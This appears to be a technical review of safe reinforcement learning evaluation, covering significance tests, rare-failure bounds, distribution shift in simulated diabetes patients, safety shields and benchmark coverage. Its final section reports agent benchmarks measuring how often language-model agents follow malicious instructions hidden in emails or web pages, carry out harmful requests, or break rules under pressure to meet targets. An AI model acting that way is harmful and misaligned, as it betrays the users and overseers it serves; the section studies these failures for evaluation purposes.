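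A comparison that finds no significant difference may have had too few runs. *Procedural Adversarial Learning* (2026) simulated a significance test for one noisy environment, with one method's true worst-case result set at 1.5 times another's. The test detected this difference 33% of the time with five seeds, 69% with ten and 84% with fifteen. The real experiment in that environment found no significant difference with five seeds, but with fifteen it found one between the new method and every baseline.

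Pass-or-fail results need the most runs because they don't record how far each run was from the threshold. In *Memory or a Clock?*, detecting a 10-point difference in the share of runs that learned the task would take 93 seeds. Counting how many runs ended within the cost limit has the same problem.

### The smallest p-value that three runs can give

With very few runs, some tests cannot give a significant result however large the difference is. Tetteh and Fleming used one of these, an exact permutation test, on FormulaOne-L2. The test starts from the assumption that two methods are equally good, so that chance alone decides which three of the six costs belong to method A. There are

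**6! / (3! × 3!) = 20**

ways to choose three costs out of six. The one-sided p-value is the share of these choices that favour A at least as strongly as the real one does. The real choice always counts, so p can never be below 1/20, or 0.05. Even if A's runs all cost 1 and B's all cost 1,000, the result only reaches the usual threshold and cannot go below it. A two-sided test, which also counts equally large differences in B's favour, cannot go below 0.10.

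One comparison tested a filter that weakened the CLIP bonus when CLIP did not clearly favour either the good or the bad descriptions. The three runs with the filter had costs of 23.15, 24.12 and 44.21, and the three without it had costs of 23.37, 43.23 and 53.89. The average cost was about a quarter lower with the filter, but a difference this large would often arise by chance. There are 20 ways to choose three of the six runs, and six of them give a total cost no higher than the filtered runs' 91.48, so p is 6/20, or 0.30.

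The minimum falls quickly as runs are added. It is 1/56 for five runs against three, 1/252 for five against five, and less than 1 in 180,000 for ten against ten.

With three runs per condition, a bootstrap interval can make a result look more conclusive than a permutation test does. On MetaDrive Easy, adding CLIP raised the catastrophe rate by 18.7 percentage points, and Tetteh and Fleming's bootstrap interval for the increase runs from 5.3 to 35.3 points, which excludes zero. But a bootstrap estimates uncertainty by resampling the existing runs, so it cannot include outcomes of a kind they missed. A permutation test on the same six catastrophe rates gives a one-sided p of 0.10. Tetteh and Fleming therefore report the increase as an important adverse result, but not a statistically established one.

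### The same experiment, run twice

Tetteh and Fleming accidentally repeated part of their MetaDrive experiment. They meant to test a new filter setting, but it never took effect, so they ran the original configuration again, with five runs at each level of difficulty. The table gives catastrophe rates.

| Setting | PPO-Lagrangian alone | With CLIP, first set | With CLIP, repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
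| Easy | 14.0% | 32.7% | 25.2% |
| Medium | 26.0% | 28.0% | 21.2% |
| Hard | 31.6% | 19.4% | 27.6% |

The two sets differ by 7.5, 6.8 and 8.2 points. Permutation tests show nothing unusual about gaps of this size, so they look like ordinary variation between runs, but they are large enough to change the conclusions. Based on the repeat alone, CLIP would seem to help on Medium, and its benefit on Hard would be 4.0 points instead of 12.2. Pooling all 15 CLIP runs on Hard gives a benefit of 9.5 points.

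Reusing a seed did not reproduce a result. Four seeds appear in both Hard sets, and their combined catastrophe rate differs by 11.5 points between the sets. One likely reason is that MetaDrive can randomise traffic independently of the scenario seed, and Tetteh and Fleming left this feature on during training. They conclude that the direction of the Hard result is detectable but its size is imprecise, which seems right, since their interval for the reduction runs from 3.2 to 21.8 points.

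The result also depends on the choice of baseline, and more runs would not have changed that. On FormulaOne-L2, agents trained with CLIP had a catastrophe rate of 8.0%. One version of PPO-Lagrangian without CLIP, trained with closely matching settings, had a rate of 2.5%. Another version, which made a quarter as many passes over each batch of experience and started from a slightly different penalty weight, had a rate of 18.3%. CLIP therefore looks 5.5 percentage points worse than the first baseline and 10.3 points better than the second.

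The p-values also reverse with the choice of baseline. On average cost, the test for an advantage from CLIP gives a p-value of 1/56 against the poorly matched baseline and 0.90 against the well-matched one. With five runs against three, 1/56 is the lowest value possible. A low p-value is evidence that two sets of runs differ, but not of why they differ. Neither comparison is good evidence about safe driving, because the well-matched baseline had only two runs and no car completed a stage of the route.

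### Failures too rare to see

A few dozen episodes are enough to notice that a policy fails 30% of the time, but not that it fails once in a thousand episodes. If a policy fails with probability p in each independent episode, the chance of n clean episodes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

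**p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.**

Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Clean episodes | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 50 (one policy in the MetaDrive tests) | 5.8% |
| 128 (one policy in the CRAX tests) | 2.3% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

A policy that completes 500 episodes without a failure could still fail about once in 170 episodes. Supporting a claim of fewer than one failure in 10,000 episodes takes about 30,000 test episodes with no failures, or about 47,000 if there is one failure.

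Medical researchers use the same rule when a drug trial finds no side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it to reviewers, who should also check how thoroughly a trial looked for harm. The same check matters for a simulator that registers only some kinds of damage. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* cautions that the rule can make an unobserved side effect seem more common than it is. The limit of 0.6% is the highest rate that is plausible given the evidence, not an estimate of the actual rate.

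Running 30,000 episodes is practical in simulation. At 1,000 steps each, they total 30 million steps, which CRAX can simulate in under two minutes at its peak speeds. The same number of episodes on a physical robot, at 40 seconds each, would take two weeks of continuous operation, not counting resets or repairs.

The rule also requires independent episodes. If a policy always chooses the same action in the same situation, running it 500 times in one fixed layout repeats a single test 500 times. Researchers cannot simply add up episodes from different policies either. If ten training runs each produce a policy with 50 clean episodes, the total is 500 episodes but only ten observations of how often training produces an unsafe policy. Even if all ten policies are truly safe, as many as 26% of future runs could produce an unsafe one.

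Choosing the best of several policies can make it look safer than it is, just as choosing the best of several settings can inflate a return. If a team tests 20 policies that each fail in 0.6% of episodes, on average one will complete 500 episodes without a failure by luck, and the 95% limit does not hold for that policy.

### A safety test that can reject the agent

One remedy is to choose a single candidate and then test it on fresh data. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) does this for language models with a method called HC-RLHF. One learned model scores each response for helpfulness, which is the reward, and another scores it for harmfulness, which is the cost. The average cost must be at most zero.

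The method has three steps:

1. Divide the available prompts into a training set and a safety set.
2. Train a candidate on the first set with a Lagrangian method, under a stricter constraint than the real one. The constraint applies to the average cost plus a margin for uncertainty, which makes the candidate more likely to pass the final test.
3. Have the candidate answer the prompts in the safety set, and calculate an upper confidence bound on its average cost.

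With m prompts, an average cost of C̄ and a standard deviation of s, the bound is

**U = C̄ + t · s / √m,**

where t depends on m and on δ, the accepted probability of error. If U is at most zero, the method returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developers might keep using the original model.

Suppose a candidate has an average cost of −0.3 with a standard deviation of 4, and δ is 0.1. With 100 safety prompts, U is about +0.22 and the candidate fails. With 400 prompts and the same average, U is about −0.04 and the candidate passes because the evidence is stronger, even though the candidate is no safer.

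Chittepu and colleagues prove that the procedure returns an unsafe model with probability at most δ. This probability is taken over all runs, including those where the test rejects the candidate and returns no model, so the fraction of returned models that are unsafe can be higher than δ. With δ = 0.1, if every candidate were slightly unsafe, the test would reject at least 90% of them, but every model that passed would be unsafe. The guarantee also covers only average cost, not the worst responses.

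The proof assumes that the safety prompts are independent and that the average cost is normally distributed, which is a good approximation for large samples. Another version of the bound assumes a known range of possible costs instead of normality. Both versions assume that users will send the same mix of prompts as in the safety set. The guarantee applies to the learned cost model's scores, so if a harmful response is scored as harmless, the safety test will also count it as harmless.

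In 30 trials with a small model and δ = 0.1, HC-RLHF never returned an unsafe model. By the rule of three, 30 trials without a failure put the failure rate below about 10%, just enough to support the promised level. However, every candidate passed the safety test, so the trials did not show whether the test would reject an unsafe one.

### Guarantees from sampled trajectories

HC-RLHF bounds an average, whereas *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (Prashant and Easwaran, 2026) bounds the probability that an agent breaks a safety rule during an episode. In the title, "approximately" means that this probability can be as high as ε, and "probably" means that the bound is wrong with probability at most δ.

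One method first trains a policy with ordinary PPO, then records N episodes and labels each one safe or unsafe. It uses these episodes to fit two barrier certificates, one strict and one lenient. A barrier certificate is a function that marks out a region of states from which the policy should stay safe. Safety is uncertain in the states between the two. In a second phase of training, the agent practises from starting points that tend to lead into this uncertain region.

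Data provide weaker evidence about a region that was fitted to them. With no violations in 1,000 episodes and δ = 0.001, a test of a single fixed rule puts an upper bound of 0.7% on the violation probability. If the researchers instead fit a function with six adjustable parameters, the bound rises to 1.6% under the theorem behind the method, because a flexible function can fit the sample partly by luck. The simplified formula that Prashant and Easwaran use gives 1.3%, which is slightly too low.

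Their experiments used N = 1,000 and δ = 0.001. The table gives their lower and upper bounds on the violation probability.

| Training | Ant | CartPole |
|---|---|---|
| After the first phase | 11% to 41% | 21% to 48% |
| After more ordinary PPO | 20% to 45% | 21% to 43% |
| After practice in the uncertain region | 9% to 18% | 10% to 15% |

The targeted practice narrowed the bounds much more than ordinary training did. But an upper bound of 15% or 18% is still far above one failure in 10,000 (0.01%), and high confidence in such a weak bound does not make the agent safer.

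Tighter bounds can require very large samples. *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions* (2026) gives a general formula for the number of samples that is sufficient:

**M ≥ (5/ε) · (ln(4/δ) + v · ln(40/ε)),**

where v measures how flexible the fitted functions are. With v = 6 and δ = 0.001, a limit of 1% takes about 29,000 samples, and a limit of 1 in 10,000 takes more than 4 million. The paper turns to the same scenario-based approach as Prashant and Easwaran to reduce these numbers, at the price of allowing only a simpler class of functions.

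Prashant and Easwaran also assume that every starting state is safe and that the strict region lies inside the lenient one. Their most demanding assumption is that the episodes they sample represent those the agent will meet in use. They call this assumption trivial, although their introduction lists differences between training and deployment among the main obstacles to safety.

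## Does an agent that was safe in training stay safe under new conditions?

When an agent meets its cost limit, it does so on average over a particular distribution of episodes. Prashant and Easwaran had to assume that their sampled episodes represent those the agent will face in use, and most benchmark results depend on the same assumption.

Suppose a robot trains in a simulator where 90% of layouts are open and 10% are crowded. Its average cost is 10 in open layouts and 100 in crowded ones, so its expected cost is

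**0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 100 = 19,**

which is within a limit of 25. Its owner then uses it in a warehouse where 30% of layouts are crowded. The robot behaves exactly as before in each kind of layout, but its expected cost is now

**0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 100 = 37.**

A kind of layout that never came up in training contributed nothing to the average training cost, so meeting the cost limit in training is no evidence of what the cost will be on that kind of layout.

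### How new is a new episode?

Safety Gym's random layouts have no fixed split between training and testing, so a good score shows only that an agent can handle new layouts from the same generator. It does not show how the agent would perform in layouts with, for example, twice as many hazards.

Testing on held-out scenarios is more demanding, but researchers have to check that the software actually holds them out. Tetteh and Fleming trained their cars on a pool of 10,000 MetaDrive scenarios and tested them on seeds 10,000 to 10,049. Every one of those seeds mapped back to a scenario in the pool, although the numbers appear to fall just outside it. As Tetteh and Fleming acknowledge, the MetaDrive catastrophe rates therefore describe driving on roads that the cars could have met in training. The pool was large enough that a car may never have met some of the test roads, but the scenarios were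 still not held out. Another of their simulators, Bullet-Safety-Gym, has no working way to fix the starting conditions, so they could not test two methods on the same episodes and instead ran 200 random episodes per policy.

Even properly held-out scenarios can be easy. Moeini, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of an agent that trains with goals on the black squares of a chessboard and is then tested on the white ones. Every test goal is new, but each lies between goals the agent already knows how to reach. To make agents extrapolate, they put goals and obstacles mostly near the centre of the map in training and mostly near the edge in testing. With x as a square's distance from the centre, the chance that it holds an obstacle is proportional to

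**e^(−αx) in training and e^(αx) in testing.**

If α is 0.5, a square four steps from the centre is about a seventh as likely to hold an obstacle as the centre square during training, and about seven times as likely during testing.

The dynamics can also change while the layout stays the same, so that the same action has a different effect. For example, a robot takes longer to stop when it carries a heavier load. The cost limit can also change while the environment stays the same. A policy trained for a limit of 25 cannot respond to a limit of 10 unless the limit is one of its inputs.

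### Training on one patient and treating nine others

*Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) studies changed dynamics in simulated diabetes patients. The same dose of insulin lowers one person's blood glucose much more than another's, and the agent has no sensor for this difference.

Their simulator tracks how food and insulin move through the body, using equations from a family of models that the US Food and Drug Administration has accepted for simulated trials. It has 30 virtual patients: ten children, ten adolescents and ten adults. Each can have type 1 diabetes with an insulin pump, type 2 with a pump, or type 2 without one. Every five minutes, the agent receives 14 readings, including a noisy glucose measurement, the insulin still active in the body and the time until the next meal. It then recommends a dose of insulin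 and an amount of carbohydrate. The simulator itself blocks some dangerous recommendations, such as insulin when glucose is below 70 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL).

The cost rises as glucose leaves the healthy range of 70 to 180 mg/dL, and rises faster on the low side, which is more dangerous in the short term. For the final results, Kwon and colleagues used clinical measures instead of reward and cost. The main one is time in range, the percentage of time that glucose stays in the healthy range. They also reported a risk index that weights dangerous readings more heavily.

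Kwon and colleagues trained eight algorithms, with three seeds each, on every combination of diabetes type and age group. They trained each policy on a single patient, in one-day episodes, then tested it for seven days on the nine other patients in the age group, without further training. The table gives time in range for the training and unseen patients, followed by the percentage points that a safety filter, called the shield, later added for each type of diabetes. RCPO is a Lagrangian method, and PCPO is a relative of CPO.

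| Algorithm | Training patient | Unseen patients | Shield: type 1 | Shield: type 2, pump | Shield: type 2, no pump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | +4.7 | +13.5 | +5.2 |
| CUP | 89.4% | 77.7% | −0.2 | +4.2 | +3.7 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% | +3.1 | +3.5 | +5.4 |
| CRPO | 84.9% | 74.5% | +7.8 | +8.0 | +11.8 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 85.3% | 75.2% | +8.1 | +14.2 | +4.5 |
| RCPO | 83.0% | 74.1% | +6.9 | +12.7 | +0.9 |
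| TRPO-Lagrangian | 82.8% | 74.4% | +5.8 | +4.1 | +0.7 |
| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | −0.1 | +2.0 | +2.9 |

Kwon and colleagues treat a policy as safe if time in range is above 80% and the risk index is below 5. Seven of the eight algorithms met both requirements on the training patient, but none did on unseen patients. The eighth, PCPO, had failed to learn the task. PPO-Lagrangian's time in range fell by 10 percentage points, which means about 2.4 more hours a day outside the healthy range.

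The algorithms that were safest on the training patient were not reliably the safest on others. FOCOPS had the second-lowest risk index on the training patient but the fifth-lowest on unseen patients, while CPO went from fourth-lowest to lowest. With three seeds, some of these changes in rank are probably due to chance.

Kwon and colleagues trained agents on only one patient in each age group because data on real patients are scarce. This is a severe test, and it doesn't show how much of the gap would disappear if agents trained on five or ten patients. The training patient in each group may also have been easier to treat than the other nine. Researchers could check this by training on each patient in turn and testing on the rest.

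### A shield between the policy and the patient

The shield checks the policy's recommendations while the policy is in use and leaves the policy itself unchanged. At each decision it works as follows:

1. It takes the insulin doses that the policy rates as most likely and pairs each with every possible meal size.
2. For each pair, a separate network forecasts the patient's glucose over the next two hours.
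3. If the forecast drops below 80 mg/dL, or rises above an upper threshold set somewhat below 180, the shield makes that pair less likely.
4. If glucose is already below 60, it skips the forecast, pushes the policy towards 15 grams of carbohydrate and discourages any insulin.

Between 60 and 80, the shield switches the forecast off, because small errors there made it recommend rescue meals over and over.

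The forecasting network must also work for patients who were not in its training data. It learns a set of typical glucose curves in advance, then finds the mixture of them that best fits the patient's recent readings. Finding this mixture takes a short calculation and no retraining.

The shield makes a risky action less likely but does not rule it out. It multiplies the policy's probability for that action by e^(−β), with β set to 5, 10 or 15, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose the policy gives a dangerous dose a probability of 90% and a safe dose 10%. With β = 5, the dangerous dose drops to about 6%. If the policy had given the dangerous dose 99.9%, the same shield would lower it only to 87%. Setting β to 15 would lower it to 0.03%, but Kwon and colleagues chose β for each algorithm based on its performance on validation data. The shield therefore works best on a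 policy that already gives safe actions a reasonable chance, and it could do little for PCPO.

Kwon and colleagues also prove a guarantee. Suppose that, with probability at least 1 − α, the forecast never overestimates glucose by more than ε during the two hours. If the shield only permits actions whose forecast stays above 70 + ε, then

**P(glucose stays at or above 70 for two hours) ≥ 1 − α.**

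With ε = 10, a permitted action has a forecast of at least 80 throughout. The forecast is at most 10 too high, so the true value is at least 70.

The forecasts may not be that accurate. On unseen patients, the average error was 30 mg/dL for children with type 1 diabetes, and it exceeded the 10 mg/dL margin in five of the nine groups. Only overestimates matter for low glucose, but when the average error is three times the margin, large overestimates are probably not rare. The theorem is still true for these five groups, but it gives little assurance. Adults and adolescents with type 2 diabetes had average errors of 8 to 9 mg/dL, which is still close to the margin.

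### How much did the shield help?

The headline gain in time in range for strong methods such as PPO-Lagrangian and CPO is given as 13–14%, but this means percentage points and applies only to type 2 diabetes with a pump. Averaged over the three diabetes types, PPO-Lagrangian gained 8.9 points and CPO gained 7.8. This still brought both back to about 87%, roughly what they achieved on their training patients. CUP, FOCOPS and TRPO-Lagrangian stayed below 80%.

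A simpler shield did more harm than good. It used fixed rules like those in commercial insulin pumps, such as stopping insulin when glucose is below 100 and falling. With PPO-Lagrangian and type 1 diabetes, it cut the rate of low-glucose events from 13.3% to 3.5% but raised the rate of high-glucose events from 2.0% to 14.2%, and time in range dropped by more than five percentage points. The forecasting shield cut low-glucose events to 4.0% and left high-glucose events at 2.4%. Blocking insulin whenever glucose is falling prevents low glucose but causes high glucose later, which a rule based on the present reading cannot take into account.

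In the main tests, patients followed every recommendation that the simulator accepted. Kwon and colleagues also tested patients who followed only half of them. With shielded PPO-Lagrangian, these patients' time in range was 80.7%, compared with 84.4% for fully compliant patients in the same test. The shield's contribution was similar for both groups, at 5.0 points with half compliance and 5.6 with full compliance. Both figures are well below the 8.9-point average from the main tests, even though the researchers picked the best of four penalty strengths for this test, so the size of the shield's benefit is uncertain.

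The forecasts also make the system about 40 times slower. This matters little when decisions are five minutes apart, but it could make the same design too slow for a drone. Forecasts based on recent readings can't predict an unannounced meal or a sudden illness. Kwon and colleagues list such events as a limitation, along with the lack of tests on real patients.

### Agents that adapt without retraining

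A shield corrects a policy that doesn't adapt. In-context reinforcement learning instead trains one network on many tasks and gives it the record of its earlier episodes as an input. On a new task, the agent's weights stay fixed, but its behaviour can change as the record grows.

Moeini and colleagues developed the first safe version, called SCARED, in 2025. Its record includes past costs as well as rewards, and it also receives the cost limit as an input. Since the agent is learning while in use, they apply the limit to each episode separately:

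**E[C_k] ≤ d for every episode k.**

If the expected cost is 40 in the first episode and 10 in the second, the average of 25 satisfies an ordinary limit of 25, but the first episode exceeds a limit of 25 applied to each episode. During training, SCARED penalises only the cost above the limit in each episode, so a low-cost episode can't offset a high-cost one. It uses a single penalty weight, which rises or falls according to the worst episode.

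In one test, the agent moves on a grid with a hidden goal and hidden obstacles. One example has 25 obstacles on 81 squares. The agent can sense only its own position, so it has to learn where the obstacles are by stepping on them. Other tests use the Point and Car robots without lidar, or running robots with a hidden speed limit. In all of them, SCARED's return rose and its cost fell from episode to episode, including on the maps with goals and obstacles near the edge. A higher cost limit made the agent bolder and raised its returns, and nearly all episodes stayed within the limit. The unseen speed limits lay within the range used in training, so they tested only interpolation.

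This kind of adaptation suits only hazards that an agent can hit a few times without unacceptable harm, because the agent learns from those collisions.

### When every deployment has its own limit

SCARED learns by acting in its training environments, whereas Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, trained networks to imitate a teacher's recorded histories. The teacher searches for the hidden goal, taking more risk when more of the cost limit remains, and then exploits what it has found. Some histories were recorded with one fixed cost limit and others with many different limits. On the grid task, training on the varied-limit histories instead of the fixed-limit ones lowered the violation rate by 8.5 points for one method and 9.7 for the other. In the navigation tasks, it nearly doubled the return but had mixed effects on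 cost.

The two methods share the same network design and training data. Safe AD simply imitates the teacher. A-Lag adds a correction while the agent is in use, multiplying the probability of each action by

**e^(−λ × predicted cost),**

much like the diabetes shield. The weight λ starts at zero and changes after every episode by the usual Lagrangian update, which A-Lag runs in use instead of in training. A-Lag predicts only the cost of the next step, however, and would miss a movement that is harmless now but leads to a collision later.

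Each test used a new task and a randomly chosen cost limit, so average cost is a poor measure of safety. Suppose an agent has a cost of 20 in each of two deployments, one with a limit of 5 and the other with a limit of 45. Its average cost is below the average limit of 25, but it exceeded the first limit by 15. Kwon and colleagues therefore also report how often each agent exceeded its own limit and by how much. The table shows the results for the two running robots.

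| Robot and method | Final return | Violation rate | Average excess in violating episodes | Average excess over all episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, Safe AD | 206.7 | 12.3% | 20 | 2.5 |
| HalfCheetah, A-Lag | 218.5 | 15.8% | 13 | 2.0 |
| Ant, Safe AD | 350.9 | 35.6% | 6 | 2.2 |
| Ant, A-Lag | 286.4 | 18.4% | 12 | 2.2 |

A-Lag had a lower average cost than Safe AD in all five environments. On HalfCheetah, though, it exceeded the limit more often, but by less each time. On Ant, it exceeded the limit about half as often, but by twice as much. It never had both a lower violation rate and a higher final return than Safe AD in the same environment.

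The improvement on Ant may not come from the correction. With the correction turned off (λ held at zero), A-Lag's violation rate was already 21.0%, compared with 35.6% for Safe AD. The two methods then choose actions in the same way, and A-Lag's extra cost predictor does not affect how the rest of the network is trained. Much of the difference could therefore be variation between training runs, of which there were three per method. Turning the correction on lowered the violation rate only from 21.0% to 18.4% and raised the average excess over all episodes from 1.6 to 2.2.

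### Finding where an agent goes wrong

A test on unseen tasks usually yields a success rate, which doesn't show where a failing agent went wrong. *Certificate-Guided Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (Subramanian, Žikelić and Bansal, 2026) proposes checking every step with a learned measure of progress, which it calls a certificate.

They use numbered families of similar tasks. In one, a car has to drive round an obstacle to a goal, and the start and goal both move one unit to the left from each task to the next. A planner supplies successful and failed drives for the first few tasks. From these, a network learns to give every position a value that meets four conditions:

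- The value is zero or more at safe positions.
- It falls by at least a fixed amount at every step until the car reaches the goal.
- It falls from one task in the family to the next.
- It is negative at unsafe positions.

If the value starts at 6 and falls by at least 0.5 per step without going below zero, the car must reach the goal within 12 steps, and it can't have hit the obstacle on the way. Subramanian and colleagues then run other agents on later tasks in the family and measure the share of steps that break a condition.

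One study compared standard algorithms with others designed to generalise, running each experiment ten times. The car experiments used 5 training tasks and 15 unseen ones, and the robot-arm experiments used 4 and 6. Agents with fewer violations solved more of the unseen tasks. Some of the algorithms designed to generalise did well without obstacles, but most did badly with them, and some broke a condition at more than 90% of steps. Adding something to avoid made it much harder for agents to transfer what they had learned, even on a simplified car task with only two coordinates.

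Part of the match between violations and failures comes from the scoring. After a collision, every remaining step counts as a violation, so a car that crashes at step 3 of 30 has a violation rate of at least 90%, however well it drove before the crash. The tasks without obstacles are better evidence because this rule doesn't affect them.

Like the agent, the certificate network has to extrapolate to later tasks and may fail on them. The proof covers only the demonstration drives, and only if the network meets all four conditions on them. If an agent finds a good route that differs from the planner's, the certificate may count it as a series of violations. The method also assumes that the environment has no randomness and that an agent cannot leave an unsafe state, which excludes the usual Safety Gym hazards, since a robot can drive through them and out again. The method looks more useful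 for locating failures within a well-understood family of tasks than for certifying that an agent is safe.

### From simulators to physical robots

Moving a policy to a physical robot changes many things at once. Sensors are noisier, floors have different friction, and motors respond with a delay. Few studies in this field test policies on physical robots. Mestres and colleagues did so with a humanoid robot and a small drone, and Yang and colleagues earlier, in 2023, with a robot that pushed a box around obstacles to a goal.

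The design of the box-pushing system helps explain why it could transfer. The learned policy chooses only where the robot should go next. A planner then works out a path that keeps a minimum distance from every obstacle, and a separate controller follows that path. Yang and colleagues could allow for noisy sensors and imprecise steering by increasing the minimum distance, without retraining the policy. If the robot must stay 10 cm from an obstacle and the combined error is at most 4 cm, a planned distance of 14 cm is enough.

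That calculation depends on knowing how large the errors can get. The method also assumes that the obstacles stand still, which would be false if a person walked through the room. It further assumes that the robot knows which objects it may touch, which would be false if it mistook a fragile object for the box.

Physical trials are slow, so they tend to be few, and a small number can show that transfer is possible but not that it is reliable. For example, 20 trials without a collision are compatible with a collision rate of up to 14%, at 95% confidence. The trials also cover only the room, objects and lighting used.

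## What does a small set of tasks leave out?

Testing under new conditions can reveal failures on a familiar task, but not kinds of harm that the benchmark doesn't count. Most suites count similar things, partly because several are derived from Safety Gym. Their shared assumptions make research manageable, but each one leaves some real hazards unrecorded.

### Hazards that don't count

The most basic assumption is that the designer knows what is unsafe and can write it down as a cost. In CRAX's Push task, a cost arises only when the robot itself touches or enters a hazard, so the block it pushes can pass through hazards without penalty. This simplification is sensible in a simulator, but a hospital robot trained under the same rule could avoid touching anyone itself and still run a heavy trolley over a patient's foot.

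Most suites also assume that harms add up. Suppose an agent runs a power grid and incurs a cost of 1 for every minute a hospital has no mains electricity. Sixty one-minute cuts and one 60-minute cut both give a total cost of 60. If the hospital's ventilators have batteries that last half an hour, the one-minute cuts may hurt nobody, but the 60-minute cut may kill patients. A designer could assign a higher cost to the later minutes of a cut, but only after realising that its length matters.

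Many costs don't reflect severity. In MetaDrive, scraping a parked car at walking pace counts the same as a motorway collision. CRAX's hazard costs are graded, but they mostly measure depth inside a circle on the floor, which is a poor measure of injury.

Most benchmark tasks involve only one agent. Two warehouse robots that have each learned to stop for obstacles can meet in a narrow aisle, stop for each other and block a fire exit. Testing either robot alone would not reveal this problem. Gu and colleagues describe multi-agent safety benchmarks alongside the single-agent ones, but Tomilin and colleagues left multi-agent methods out of their evaluation of CRAX, and Ramanujam and colleagues list multi-agent interaction as future work for SafeOR-Gym.

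Finally, most of the tasks involve moving a body around. Seven of the eight in CRAX do, and in the eighth the agent moves an arm. In such tasks, an action that causes harm usually does so within moments. But an agent that schedules maintenance for an industrial compressor can postpone a service today and cause a breakdown three weeks later. SafeOR-Gym has a task of this kind, but an agent could do well on every robot suite without facing a delay that long.

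### A different winner for each kind of task

The choice of tasks also affects which method looks best. P3O won the most CRAX environments overall, ahead of FOCOPS, but the results look very different when the tasks are split into two halves.

| Method | Wins on Goal, Push, Circle and Reach | Wins on Velocity, Height, Lift and Pathway | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| P3O | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| FOCOPS | 6 | 0 | 6 |
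| CRPO | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| PPO | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| PPOCost | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| PPO-PID | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| PPO-Sauté | 1 | 0 | 1 |

FOCOPS would be the clear winner on a suite with only the navigation and reaching tasks, and P3O would rank well behind. Their positions would be reversed if the suite had only the walking tasks. Adding just one more task like Push, where FOCOPS won at all three levels, would have put it ahead overall.

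Tomilin and colleagues only slightly exaggerate when they describe FOCOPS as worst on forward locomotion. Of the eight methods, it had the lowest return outright in seven of the 12 walking environments and was near the bottom in the others. It apparently failed to learn to walk well. The cost limit doesn't seem to have held it back, because its average cost was below 8 in all 12 environments, against a limit of 25. Its lead on Goal and Push is also fragile, since three rival methods overtook it there once they used a smaller clip value.

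Rankings change again on tasks without robots. Ramanujam and colleagues tested eight methods on eight planning problems from SafeOR-Gym and compared them in two steps. They first kept the methods that are Pareto-efficient, meaning that no other method had both a higher reward and a lower cost. They then scored these methods by

**S = α × reward − (1 − α) × cost,**

with reward and cost rescaled to run from 0 to 1. An α near 1 represents someone who cares mostly about reward, and an α near 0 someone who cares mostly about safety. They tried 101 values of α, and the best method on a problem is the one that wins for the largest share of them.

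| Method | CRAX: wins (of 24) | Planning: within the cost limit (of 8) | Planning: Pareto-efficient | Planning: best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P3O | 8 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| FOCOPS | 6 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| CRPO | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | Not tested | 5 | 7 | 3 |

P3O, the overall winner in CRAX, was not the best method on any planning problem. TRPO-Lagrangian did best on those problems, although it had earned only a third of PPO's return on Safety Gym's robots. The difference in tasks may not fully explain these results. The two groups also used different software and settings, and a method can rank best under the planning rule even if it exceeds the cost limit, which would disqualify it in CRAX.

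Some planning problems are hard in a way that the robot tasks aren't. Ramanujam and colleagues count a problem as reasonably solved if a method gets within 35% of the best possible reward at a cost below 25. No method managed this on three of the eight problems, which involve blending fuels and scheduling batches in a chemical plant. If a process needs at least 10 tonnes of material and only 9.9 are left, it can't run at all, and every later step that depends on it is late. When a robot steers slightly further from a hazard, by contrast, the result usually changes only slightly. The methods learn by making small changes to a policy, so sudden jumps in reward and cost make learning unstable.

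### Twelve AI models on four benchmarks

The same problem affects tests of AI agents built on language models, which can send emails, run code and use other tools. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 40 such benchmarks and ran 12 models on four of them. AgentHarm tests whether an agent will carry out harmful requests. AgentDojo and InjecAgent test whether it will follow malicious instructions hidden in the emails, web pages or other data it reads. ODCV-Bench tests whether it will break rules when under pressure to meet a target. The table gives the percentage of unsafe results for five of the models.

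| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4% | 100% | 0% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6% | 100% | 0% | 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 100% | 0% | 45% |
| Grok 4.20 | 74% | 40% | 2% | 67% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | – | 92% | 42% | 16% |

Grok was the least safe model on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench but the safest on AgentDojo. Li and colleagues measured agreement across the four rankings with Kendall's W, which is 1 if all the rankings are identical and 0 if there is no agreement. For the 11 models with complete results, W was 0.10, with a p-value of 0.94. Four random rankings would average 0.25, so the benchmarks agreed less than expected by chance.

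Some disagreement between the benchmarks is expected because they cover three different risks. But AgentDojo and InjecAgent test the same risk, and three leading models still failed every test on one and passed every test on the other.

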